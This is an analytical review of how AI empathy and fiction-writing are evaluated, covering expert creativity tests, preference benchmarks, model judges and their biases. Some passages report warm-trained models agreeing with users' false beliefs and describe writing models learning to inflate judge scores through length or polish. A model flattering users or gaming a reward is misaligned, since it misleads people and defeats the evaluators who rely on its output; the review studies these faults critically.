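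Telling a model to be warm, without training it, had smaller and less consistent effects. The published paper is more cautious than the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), which had tried cold training on only two models. The change from "makes" to "can reduce" in the title is justified, because the study tested one method of training for warmth on models from 2024, and companies may use methods that reward warmth and accuracy together. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, but it is not yet known whether that would work.

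Ratings of how caring a reply sounds would probably have favoured the warm models, so a test of empathy has to score comfort and agreement separately, as Chi and colleagues did with soothing and endorsing. One way is to write two versions of each message that express the same distress, one with a true belief and one with a false belief. An empathic and honest model would comfort the person in both versions but agree only with the true belief. A flattering model would comfort and agree in both, but could get the same score as the honest model on a single empathy scale.

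This is easy to arrange for a question about the shape of the Earth, but much harder for a quarrel with a sister, because the model hears only one side and nobody can look up who was right. Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs that warm models also sided with users too readily when asked for personal advice. To test for this, a tester could have both people describe the quarrel to the model in separate conversations. If the model tells each of them that they are right, it has contradicted itself, and the tester can see this without knowing who was right.

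### Later wellbeing

The comparisons of human and AI replies measured how people reacted to a message, usually right after reading it. *HEART* warns that preference "does not equal effectiveness". An awkward reply that tells someone a hard truth may help more than a smooth one, and the benefit might appear only after the person acts on the reply.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite an experiment that measured how a conversation affected people rather than how they rated the replies. People who disclosed their emotions for 25 minutes benefited emotionally and psychologically, whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. This suggests that a chatbot can be of some help to a person in distress, but it doesn't show that a higher-rated chatbot helps more, because the benefit may have come from putting the feelings into words.

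To test whether empathy ratings are linked to wellbeing, a trial could randomly assign people to models that differ in rated empathy and follow their mood and relationships for several weeks. Asking people to rate a chatbot and checking on them a month later would not be enough, because those who were already recovering might give higher ratings. The ratings would then predict recovery even if the chatbot had not helped. The trial would also need a group whose model was equally warm but readier to disagree, because agreement with a mistaken grievance might lift someone's mood that evening but prolong the quarrel.

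## Expert tests of creativity in short stories

A short story's score has to come from somebody's opinion, because there is no outcome to check, as there is when researchers follow people who received support to see whether they felt better. Creativity researchers have mostly asked experts for that opinion, but the researchers differ on whether to tell the experts what to look for.

### Agreement as the standard

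The social psychologist Teresa Amabile set out the best-known method, the consensual assessment technique, in 1982. She defined creativity by observers' judgement rather than a list of features, calling a product creative "to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative" (quoted in *A Scattered CAT*, Cseh and Jeffries, 2019).

The judges must know the field. They work alone, without training or a definition of creativity, and rate the works against one another instead of against the greatest works in the field. Each judge sees the works in a different random order. The researchers use the Spearman–Brown formula to calculate how reliable the panel's average is, and usually want at least 0.70. According to *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011), reliability in this method is equivalent to validity, so a poem is highly creative if suitable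 judges agree that it is. The only other check is whether creativity ratings can be separated from ratings of technical skill and liking, since judges might call a work creative just because they enjoyed it.

Two panels can each agree among themselves and still disagree with each other. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, asked 10 published poets and 106 students to rate the creativity of 205 short science-fiction poems. The reliability of the average rating was 0.83 for the poets and 0.94 for the students, so each panel was internally consistent. But the two panels' averages correlated at only 0.22. Random error can't explain this, because correcting for it raises the correlation only to about 0.24.

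The students passed mainly because there were so many of them. With panels of ten, reliability would be 0.80 for the poets and 0.58 for the students. But the technique doesn't fix the size of a panel. Amabile thought a panel should have as many judges as it needs to reach acceptable agreement, so a researcher can keep adding judges until the panel passes. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that students can't stand in for poets. This seems right, but only because they had already decided that poets were the appropriate observers. Agreement among judges can't settle Hume's question of who counts as a qualified critic, which has to be answered first.

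Expertise also matters more for some works than for others. Cseh and Jeffries cite studies in which novices' ratings agreed with experts' more for short stories than for poems, and closely tracked critics' ratings of films. Novices can learn an expert standard quickly. Hennessey and colleagues describe an experiment in which untrained judges first saw 16 drawings with experts' ratings. The judges then rated a new set of drawings, and their ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.91 on average.

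### Fourteen questions about a story

A writer can't tell from a panel's rating what is wrong with a story. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) also used independent experts, but had them answer 14 yes-or-no questions about each story. These questions make up the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, and a story's score is the number it passes.

The name comes from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which ask people to do things such as list unusual uses for an object. They score how many ideas a person has (fluency), how varied they are (flexibility), how rare they are (originality) and how detailed they are (elaboration). Eight writers and writing teachers suggested 126 ways to apply these four headings to fiction, and the researchers sorted the suggestions into 14 groups. The fit is loose in places. Fluency, for example, covers pacing, endings, coherence,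 literary devices and the balance between scene and summary.

Other questions ask whether:

- the story has turns that are both surprising and appropriate
- it presents even unlikeable characters' views convincingly
- it avoids clichés
- an average reader would get an original idea from it
- it works on more than one level of meaning.

Here is an invented passage to try the last of these on:

> Dad filled the kettle before I had my coat off. He set out three cups, looked at them, and put one back. "You'll want to be away before dark," he said. It was half past eleven in the morning.

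Most raters would probably pass this passage. It describes only a man making tea, but it implies that somebody who used to drink from the third cup has gone, and that he would rather be alone than talk about it. The passage would fail if he said, "I've been so lonely since your mother died, and I don't know how to tell you." Several experts in the study complained that characters in machine-written stories explained their feelings this way.

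The passage could also lose a mark for the third cup. A place set by mistake for someone who has died is a familiar device in stories about grief, so one rater might fail the passage for cliché while another might pass it because of the last line. Dividing creativity into questions shows where two raters differ, but answering each question still takes literary judgement.

### Professional and machine stories in 2023

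The researchers took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and had GPT-4 summarise each plot in one sentence. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 then each wrote a story from every summary, which made 48 stories including the originals. The models' drafts tended to be too short, so the researchers had the models expand them to within 200 words of the original's length. Ten new experts, including writing lecturers, literary agents and trained writers, judged the stories without knowing who or what had written them. Three experts read each story, giving 2,016 verdicts.

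| What the question covers | *New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Agreement between experts (kappa) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 91.7% | 55.6% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 0.27 |
| Pacing | 94.4% | 61.1% | 52.8% | 8.3% | 0.39 |
| Scene and summary | 91.7% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 8.3% | 0.27 |
| Literary devices | 88.9% | 13.9% | 36.1% | 5.6% | 0.37 |
| Ending | 91.7% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 8.3% | 0.48 |
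| Inner and outer life | 91.7% | 36.1% | 19.4% | 16.7% | 0.32 |
| Range of perspectives | 72.2% | 19.4% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 0.44 |
| Surprising, fitting turns | 88.9% | 30.6% | 19.4% | 11.1% | 0.39 |
| Original form | 63.9% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 2.8% | 0.41 |
| Freedom from cliché | 91.7% | 19.4% | 44.4% | 2.8% | 0.40 |
| Original theme | 75.0% | 11.1% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 0.66 |
| Believable world | 94.4% | 58.3% | 41.7% | 16.7% | 0.33 |
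| Developed characters | 61.1% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 0.31 |
| Levels of meaning | 88.9% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 2.8% | 0.66 |
| Average | 84.7% | 30.0% | 27.9% | 8.7% | 0.41 |

The gap was very large, and the experts' preferences matched it. They ranked the *New Yorker* story first of the four in 89% of cases. All three models are now obsolete, so the pass rates only describe AI-written fiction as of 2023.

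The comparison put even the models of 2023 at a disadvantage. They wrote from a one-sentence summary of somebody else's plot, and their drafts were repeatedly stretched, which is a poor way to get good pacing. The experts also read the four stories in a group one after another. They later attributed more than 80% of the GPT stories to AI, and an expert who suspects this early may mark a story down on every question. The test also leans towards one kind of fiction, and the researchers warn of a Western, "highbrow" bias. The eight writers who helped devise the questions had refined their suggestions using a sample story that also came from *The New Yorker*.

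The three models were even worse as judges than as writers. Their average kappas with the experts' majority verdict were 0.02, 0.04 and −0.01. On the question about levels of meaning, one of the two on which the experts agreed most, no model scored above 0.02.

### Why totals agree better than single answers

Experts agreed much more on whether a theme was original (0.66) than on whether a story was coherent (0.27). This is surprising, since coherence sounds more objective. One reason may be that coherence has several meanings. A story can be easy to follow but leave part of its plot unresolved, or jump around in time and still make sense.

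The correlation between experts in the total number of passes they gave each story was 0.69, well above the average kappa of 0.41 for single questions. Two experts could give a story the same total while disagreeing on every question. If one passes it on seven of the 14 questions and the other passes it on the remaining seven, both totals are 7.

More often, agreement improves because quirks average out over the questions, as they do over raters in the Spearman–Brown formula. One expert may be strict about metaphors and the other about endings, but each quirk affects only one answer in 14. If every question reflected the same shared opinion and all other differences were independent quirks, agreement of 0.41 on single questions would give totals that correlate at:

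14 × 0.41 / (1 + 13 × 0.41) = 0.91

The actual figure of 0.69 is much lower. Either the questions measure partly different things, or an expert who dislikes a story marks it down on many questions at once, and adding up the answers doesn't correct for that.

The choice of stories probably raised the correlation too. The average totals were 11.9 passes for *The New Yorker*, 4.2 for Claude, 3.9 for GPT-4 and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. Experts who could tell these four levels apart, but didn't agree at all on which *New Yorker* story was best, would still produce an overall correlation of 0.69 if their totals for stories from the same source had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The result therefore shows that experts can separate published fiction from weak machine fiction, but not that the test can rank two good stories, which it would have to do for current models.

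### Newer models on the same questions

Later studies have mostly replaced the experts with model judges. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on eight creative tasks, including some of the Torrance writing questions. It kept only questions on which the original experts' agreement was at least 0.4, which excluded coherence, pacing and character development. It used the alternative annotator test to check the model judge against people. The largest models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, led smaller open ones by about 15% in creative writing, but had no significant lead in tasks such as thinking of unusual uses for a bottle. Novelty scores often correlated weakly or negatively with the other scores, so a model that writes more polished stories is not necessarily more original.

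The questions can produce scores that mean very little if they aren't checked against human judgements. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) turned the 14 questions into ratings from 1 to 10 and had three models apply them to long stories. The researchers dropped one model, which gave a 10 in 93% of cases. The other two agreed so little that their averaged ratings had an intraclass correlation of only 0.21. Liu and colleagues also cite a better result from an evaluator that uses reference texts, which judged pairs of stories with up to 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

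### Imitations of known authors

Experts can judge the same model's writing differently after it has had further training. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, did the same task from the same instructions. These contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen.

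The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a small, specific set of texts. They trained a separate version for each of 30 living authors on that author's complete works, cut into short excerpts. Each excerpt came with a description of its content, so the model learned to turn the description into the author's prose. The researchers left the original passages that the writers and models were imitating out of the training data.

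The 28 writers also served as expert readers, but never judged their own work. The other readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online. Readers saw one human and one AI passage without labels and chose which was better written. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage that better captured its style.

| How often readers chose the AI passage | Experts | General readers |
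| --- | --- | --- |
| Style, AI with instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Quality, AI with instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |
| Quality, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |

The figures for fine-tuned AI are the paper's own, and the others are calculated from its odds ratios. Those odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were, because each one divides the AI's odds of winning by the human's, which squares the ordinary odds. For example, experts judging style preferred the fine-tuned model 74% of the time, or about 2.85 wins for every loss. Squaring 2.85 gives about 8.1, which is close to the reported odds ratio of 8.16 but could be misread as eight wins for every loss.

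In these terms, the experts went from a clear preference for human prose to a slight preference for the fine-tuned AI's, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 63%. Their verdicts on style changed much more. General readers had already preferred the AI's prose before fine-tuning, though they hardly agreed with one another on individual pairs (a kappa of 0.08 for quality, against 0.41 for the experts). The paper reports that the experts' agreement increased after fine-tuning, but its printed figures show an increase only for quality, from 0.41 to 0.67. For style, agreement fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.54.

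This is partly because fine-tuning removed the marks of machine writing. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions alone but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, experts less often chose passages that the detector scored as more machine-like. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that link, so the experts were mostly put off by other things.

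Readers chose the fine-tuned AI more often than the human for style with 29 of the 30 authors, and for quality with 28. The finding is solid within the limits of the test, but it doesn't show that the AI had become a better writer than the experts. The experts were imitating other people's styles, which few of them do for a living. Each had 20 excerpts to work from, while the fine-tuned model had learned from everything the author had published. A fairer contest would give the writers time to study the complete works, or let them write in their own voices. The passages were also too short for most of the Torrance questions about endings, pacing and structure.

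*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers. It also reports that when the writers learned which passages they had preferred, many shifted from valuing the quality of the text to valuing the process and intention behind it. They may have been saving face, or they may have been expressing a sincere view about why fiction matters, which a blind comparison of passages can't test.

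### Criteria that resist wording

The models in the imitation study had a written description of each author's style, and it didn't get them close enough to satisfy the experts. Every scoring guide for a model judge depends on such descriptions. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tried to find out which qualities words can convey to a model at all. Their test works like a guessing game:

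1. One model, the sender, gets a description of a concept, such as "the joke ends with a surprise", and labels a set of texts yes or no.
2. A second model, the receiver, sees the texts and the labels but not the description. It writes down the rule that it thinks the sender used.
3. The sender applies both the original description and the receiver's rule to new texts, and the researchers measure how much one set of labels reveals about the other.

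A sender that answers yes to everything gets no credit, because its labels carry no information. The researchers also searched for the best wording of each description, so that poor wording wouldn't count against the concept. They ran the game on 1,270 concepts from fields such as humour, creative writing and peer review, using 14 models of different sizes. They also projected how the results would change as models improved. For comparison, they used simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

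The models could already convey 321 concepts about as well as the simple rules. These were often local patterns, such as a set-up followed by a punchline. Performance on another 884 was still improving with model size, including qualities of a whole text such as the coherence of a story's world. On the remaining 65, such as "comic voice", performance levelled off below the standard. GPT-5.6, far more capable than any of the 14 models, also fell short on all 65.

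Spangher and colleagues describe these 65 concepts as mainly about identity and social groups, such as who wrote a text and which community would get its jokes. Their own classification puts only 23% of them in that category, and another 15% in one for features that lie beyond the text. Both kinds of concept seem harder to convey, but together they make up only 38% of the list.

Adding examples to the descriptions hardly helped, although 16 rated drawings had been enough to bring untrained people's judgments into line with experts'. The models got only four examples each, and judging drawings is a different task. Fine-tuning on an author's complete works did change the experts' verdicts on imitations, but it involves far more examples than a description could hold. Spangher and colleagues didn't fine-tune models on individual concepts, so models might still be able to learn "comic voice"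 from enough good examples.

People often agree on the concepts that the models fail on. Spangher and colleagues found earlier studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 concepts, and people agreed at least moderately (0.40 or above) on 28 of the 37 (76%). Annotators agreed at 0.72 on whom a dark joke was aimed at, for instance, and at 0.82 on whether a television scene was a parody. By contrast, people agreed poorly on 53% of the 679 other concepts with studies. Models can therefore pass on a rule consistently even where people don't share one, and the rule may be wrong. For example, a sender that labelled longer stories as better would do well in the game.

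The 76% is weaker evidence of a human advantage than it sounds. The search found no measurements of human agreement on the other 28 of the 65 concepts. People in the earlier studies also had an easier task, since annotators normally receive the definition and often some training, while the receiving model had to work out the rule from labels. A direct comparison would give people the same task as the receiving model.

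Agreement also depends heavily on the study. For "originality of premise", Spangher and colleagues use a figure of 0.19, which comes from research on jokes. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* agreed at 0.66 on whether a story offered an original idea, perhaps because the stories they judged ranged from *The New Yorker* to GPT-3.5. If Spangher and colleagues had used that study instead, originality would have counted as something people agree on.

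## Predicting which of two texts readers prefer

A preference benchmark measures how often a model picks the text that people preferred from a pair, so its makers don't have to state the criteria for good writing. Guessing scores 50%. Developers use these benchmarks to choose the model judges and reward models that grade or train other models. The meaning of a score depends on whose preferences the makers recorded and how they chose the pairs.

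### How WritingPreferenceBench chose its pairs

Reward models score about 95% on a standard test that rewards spotting unsafe answers and factual mistakes. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, wanted to know how models do when neither text contains an obvious error. They built WritingPreferenceBench, with 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, as follows:

1. Two creative-writing teachers planned tasks in 51 categories, from poetry and fantasy to product manuals, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the plans into full instructions. One asks for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a cupboard.
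2. Twenty models each wrote five texts for every task.
3. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the instructions.
4. Eleven professional raters had eight hours of training, including practice on 50 examples. They then scored texts from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative and fit to publish).
5. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three raters favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and nothing else, such as a large difference in length, could explain the preference.

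Ying and colleagues report that the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840, although they describe the pairs as matched for length. The medians are closer (962 and 792), so a minority of very long texts causes much of the gap. A judge that always picked the longer text might still beat chance, but the published results don't include such a judge for comparison.

### What the filter does to accuracy

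The agreement rule can remove pairs only because raters scored each text separately and could give both the same score. If they had simply chosen between the two texts, at least two of the three would always have agreed. Some pairs still pass the rule by chance. If readers in general see no difference between two texts, and each rater is equally likely to favour the first, the second or neither, at least two of the three will agree on a winner 52% of the time. The one-point rule should remove some of these pairs, but the "right answer" for any that remain is random.

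But the filter mostly removes pairs without a clear winner. The preferred English texts averaged 2.9 and the others 1.6, so a typical pair has one text that raters thought publishable and one they found predictable or formulaic. Suppose half of all pairs have a clear winner, and a judge agrees with a typical reader on 80% of those and 50% of the rest. Its accuracy is 65% on all pairs but 80% once the pairs without a clear winner are removed. A score on WritingPreferenceBench therefore measures whether a model sees differences that were clear to trained raters, not how often it would agree with a reader about two texts picked at random.

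Removing flawed texts has the opposite effect, because a clean text against a garbled one is the easiest kind of pair.

### Results on WritingPreferenceBench

The researchers tested general-purpose models as judges, along with two kinds of reward model. One kind scores each text, and the higher-scoring text counts as its choice. The other, a generative reward model, writes a comparison of the two texts and then picks one.

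| Kind of model | Models tested | Average accuracy | Range across models and languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General models as judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0–68.7% |
| Reward models that give a number | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | about 65% | 50.3–81.8% |

The seven reward models averaged 58.2%. These are poor results on pairs that trained people found fairly clear, but the paper overstates this by calling the first two averages indistinguishable from chance. With 1,200 English pairs, a model that guessed would rarely score above 53%, and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7%. The averages are low partly because other models scored below 50%.

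The paper reports in its summary that generative reward models reach 81.8%, and concludes that judging style may require explicit reasoning. The 81.8% is one model's score in one language. A model of the same size from the same series, which also reasons before it chooses, scored 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese. OpenAI's o3, a general model built for reasoning, scored 48.1% in English. The printed results also need checking, because two of the reward models that output a numeric score have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

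Accuracy varied widely between genres, but some genres had very few pairs. One reward model's 18.2% on Chinese poetry, which the paper calls a catastrophic failure, appears to be two correct answers out of 11. Guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time, and with 21 models and eight genres in two languages, a few such results are likely. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 general models scored below 50%, some as low as 17%. There seem to be only about 23 pairs, and all the models judged the same ones, so the 13 low scores are far from independent. Still, the models seem to share a taste in scripts that differs from the raters'.

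### LitBench and what votes measure

Professional raters are expensive. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses votes from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt. It has 2,480 pairs of stories for testing and another 43,827 for training reward models.

Votes depend on more than quality. Stories posted earlier have more time to collect them, so the researchers used a pair only if the story with more votes was posted later. They required at least ten votes for each story and a gap of at least 25% between the two counts. Longer stories won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they discarded pairs until long and short stories won equally often. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy. One trained on about a million pairs with the timing rule but no length correction reached 70%, but chose the longer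 story in most cases.

Other influences are harder to remove. Fein and colleagues cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and research suggesting that people vote partly for social reasons. They also read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, while losing ones tended to be dry or confusing. The votes reflect a real preference, but they may undervalue quiet stories that need a second reading.

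The best general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of pairs, and the best reward models trained on LitBench reached 78%. In some of the prompts they tried, the researchers told the judge to predict Reddit's votes, so the general models' scores may partly measure knowledge of Reddit. The trained models' accuracy fell to 72% when they had to explain their choice before making it, which is further evidence that judges of writing don't need explicit reasoning.

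Scores on LitBench are higher than on WritingPreferenceBench, but the tests differ in too many ways to say why. People wrote LitBench's stories, which may vary more in quality, and the benefit of training on votes shrank when models wrote the stories. The researchers had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their reward model picked the best and worst of each set. People preferred the story it ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41%. That is a small margin between the best and worst of 64 stories, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

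Other work also offers mixed evidence on whether training judges on human ratings helps. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a small model that learned from readers' reviews and matched human ratings of novels better than GPT-4o did. It also describes a study in which such training gave no advantage over a simple prompt.

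### Newer judges

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) retested the general-model approach with models available by mid-2026. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, includes 263 pairs of texts from WritingPreferenceBench. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and its accuracy is averaged over both orders.

A judge that picks whichever text comes first will be right in one order and wrong in the other, so it will score 50% on that pair. We can use this and the published figures to estimate how accurate each judge was on the pairs where it chose the same text in both orders. The last column below shows these estimates.

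| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs on which the choice flipped | Estimated accuracy on the other pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B (with reasoning) | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B (without reasoning) | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
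| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

Giving the judges written criteria barely changed their average score, from 57.7% to 57.8%. With 263 pairs, a gap of a few points between two models could easily be due to chance. More capable models were not clearly better judges, since GPT-5.2 scored close to random guessing.

Consistency also differs from accuracy. Kimi-K2.6 rarely changed its choice, but its stable choices were only slightly better than chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed its choice on most pairs but did well on the rest. Its reversals may mean that it rates the two texts as nearly equal, and a developer could treat those pairs as ties.

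Models are much better at identifying a text's features than at predicting whether readers will prefer it to another. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people labelled 100 stories for features such as genre, tone and whether the story was complete. They agreed with one another 91.6% of the time, and a model judge agreed with their combined labels 89.9% of the time.

One recent attempt to improve judges deals with their reasons. A model that solves a hard mathematics problem by a bad method will seldom reach the right answer, but a judge with bad reasons will still pick the right text half the time. Training that rewards only the pick therefore reinforces bad reasons as well as good ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use 12,000 human critiques to train a second model that lists the points a good critique should make. It then marks each point as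 covered, missing or wrong in the judge's own critique, and the marks become a score:

critique score = 2 × covered / (2 × covered + missing + 2 × wrong)

A critique that covers three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The judge gets this bonus only when it also picks the right text, so a persuasive case for the wrong text adds nothing to its reward. The method improved accuracy on seven benchmarks, including LitBench, for both models the researchers trained.

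### Judges' liking for model-written text

WritingPreferenceBench contains only machine-written texts and LitBench only human-written ones, so neither tests how a judge compares a human-written text with a machine-written one. Such mixed pairs seem harder. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports an evaluation that was 94% accurate on pairs of machine-written stories but only 54% accurate on pairs with one human-written and one machine-written story.

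The study by Tutone and colleagues suggests a reason. Readers rated human and machine stories about equally on nine of 11 qualities and favoured the machine stories on the other two, authenticity and level of detail. The model judge favoured the machine stories on all 11. For surprise, readers gave the human stories a slightly higher average than the machine stories (3.20 against 3.07), while the judge gave them a slightly lower one (4.77 against 4.90). The judge's creativity ratings were most closely related to its ratings for detail and unrelated to its ratings for surprise, whereas readers' creativity ratings were related to both.

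The judge's preference is better described as one for machine prose in general than as self-preference, the paper's term, because the judge was a Llama model and none of the stories came from Llama. The near-tie among readers is also less certain than it looks. Most of the 115 readers were native Italian speakers, and anyone who read the human stories in Italian was reading a model's sentences, because Gemini had translated them. Each story also had only about two ratings.

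*Is the Judge Its Twin?* tests whether the training that makes a model's writing predictable also teaches it to prefer predictable writing, which could explain such a bias. The study measured predictability by recording the probability that another model gave to each successive word or word fragment in a story. After the first stage of training, the typical probability rose from about 12% to 21% in Zephyr, one of the two model families, and rose less in the other, OLMo-2.

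When the models judged which of two stories was better, training did not increase any model's preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point, though an increase of about five points can't be ruled out for the pairs that differed most. When they judged which story was "more creative", training made them favour longer stories and left them unable to reliably tell a story from the same words in random order.

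These results are compatible with the Llama judge's bias. The models were small, and no judge read stories from its own family, so the study couldn't detect self-preference. A finished judge may like machine prose because it is detailed and polished, whether or not it is predictable. A preference for predictable stories also isn't always a fault. When the researchers tried to produce less predictable stories of equal quality, several were incoherent, and the two human raters preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs.

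### Readers and the *New York Times* quiz

A judge's preference for machine prose is a bias only if readers don't share it, and many do. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers found the model's story more enjoyable than the human one in 67% of ratings. Some participants understood kitsch in terms of fluency. Those among them who thought the machine story was kitschier still enjoyed it more 80% of the time. Experts can react very differently. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, they preferred human imitations of well-known authors 82.7% of the time before the models were fine-tuned.

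In March 2026 the *New York Times* published a quiz on the same question. According to FlowingData (2026), its makers were Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson. Claude Opus 4.5 received five passages by well-known writers and wrote its own version of each, and readers chose the passage they preferred. An online essay, *Problems with AI prose*, gives the results:

| Source of the human passage | Chose the human passage | Chose Claude's |
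| --- | --- | --- |
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 51% | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 35% | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 56% | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 52% | 48% |

Readers preferred the human passages 49% of the time on average. The essay's writer preferred the human passage in every pair and was baffled by the results. In one pair, Le Guin's wizard warns that "To light a candle is to cast a shadow", which is literally true and makes the moral point. Claude's version has a healer say that a fever brought down "will rise again somewhere". The writer objects that this isn't an example of a cure having a downside, and that Claude never explains how it would happen.

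An even split can hide strong preferences on both sides. The quiz is also a weak test of writing in general. FlowingData points out that the passages are too short to test sustained coherence, where human writers would probably do better. A blog post, *AI or Humans?* (2026), notes that the AI had chosen the human passages, that not all of them are especially good, and that many readers of poetry would recognise one of them at once. The participants were also self-selected. Still, the result suggests that a model judge that always preferred Claude's passages would be wrong about roughly half of these readers, as would one that always preferred the human passages.

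### Training a writer on a flawed judge

A biased judge does more damage in training than in a ranking. To improve a writing model, a developer can have it produce many drafts, score them with a judge, and train the model towards the highest-scoring drafts. The model then learns whatever raises the score. With LitBench's uncorrected reward model, the easiest way to raise the score would be to write longer stories.

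Suppose a judge scores stories by adding their quality and their polish, which are unrelated, and a model's drafts vary equally in both. Choosing the best-scoring of 16 drafts raises both quality and polish by about 1.25 standard deviations on average, whereas a perfect judge would raise quality by 1.77. If the model becomes reliably competent, its drafts might vary only half as much in quality as in polish, and the chosen draft would then gain four times as much polish as quality. The same bias therefore does more harm as the model improves, because its drafts differ less in quality. If extra polish also makes a story worse, quality can fall while the score rises.

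Tutone and colleagues warn of a loop in which models select the training texts for later models and grade the results, which could make writing more uniform and eliminate rarer styles. Their study doesn't test this. Their judge gave every machine story the same mark for creativity, and a model trained on such marks would learn nothing from them.

Comparing drafts in pairs avoids that problem. *UniCreative* (2026), which trains a writing model this way, argues that it also discourages tricks such as wordiness. A judge's preference for a quality cancels out when both drafts have that quality equally. But the judge will still favour the more polished draft, and the flipped verdicts in LongJudgeBench show that comparisons have a bias of their own.

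Developers can look for these faults before training by swapping the order of two texts, padding one of them, or mixing in human stories that readers rated equally good. They also need people to compare the writing model's stories from before and after training, because a second model judge may have the same preferences as the first. The choice of people matters too, because a model trained with a judge that favors polish might appeal to most of the readers who enjoyed the kitschier story but not to the experts.

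## Nonsense prose and author labels as tests of literary judgement

Swapping the order of two texts and padding one of them are both controlled alterations, in which the tester changes one thing and compares the judge's verdicts before and after. Some changes should lower a rating, such as having the father who sets out three cups announce that he has been lonely since his wife died. Others, such as moving a text from first place to second, should have no effect. People only have to agree on what the change should do, which is usually much easier than agreeing on how good the text is or whether experts or ordinary readers are the better judges of it.

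A judge needs to pass both kinds of test, because one that gives every story a 5 will ignore irrelevant changes but also miss a ruined ending. A judge that passes both may still have poor taste, since noticing damage takes less skill than telling a good story from a very good one.

Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, damaged texts in several ways and had language models rate them again. Damaging a text's structure lowered its rating by 2.8 points, and damaging its voice lowered it by 2.3. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered it by only 0.41 (± 0.46), so the ratings seem to have depended on more than impressive words.

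### Heilig's nonsense sentences

Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's models to rate the literary quality of a short text as its vocabulary became more literary and it lost its meaning. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, he started with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera, then worked in more and more words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. The models rated each version out of ten, and he repeated the tests many times. The most extreme versions meant almost nothing; one includes the words "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void".

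Heilig published a first experiment in August 2025, and by March 2026 he had tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The models consistently rated nonsense prose higher, and switching on their reasoning features did not solve the problem. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower a model's assessment of the argument.

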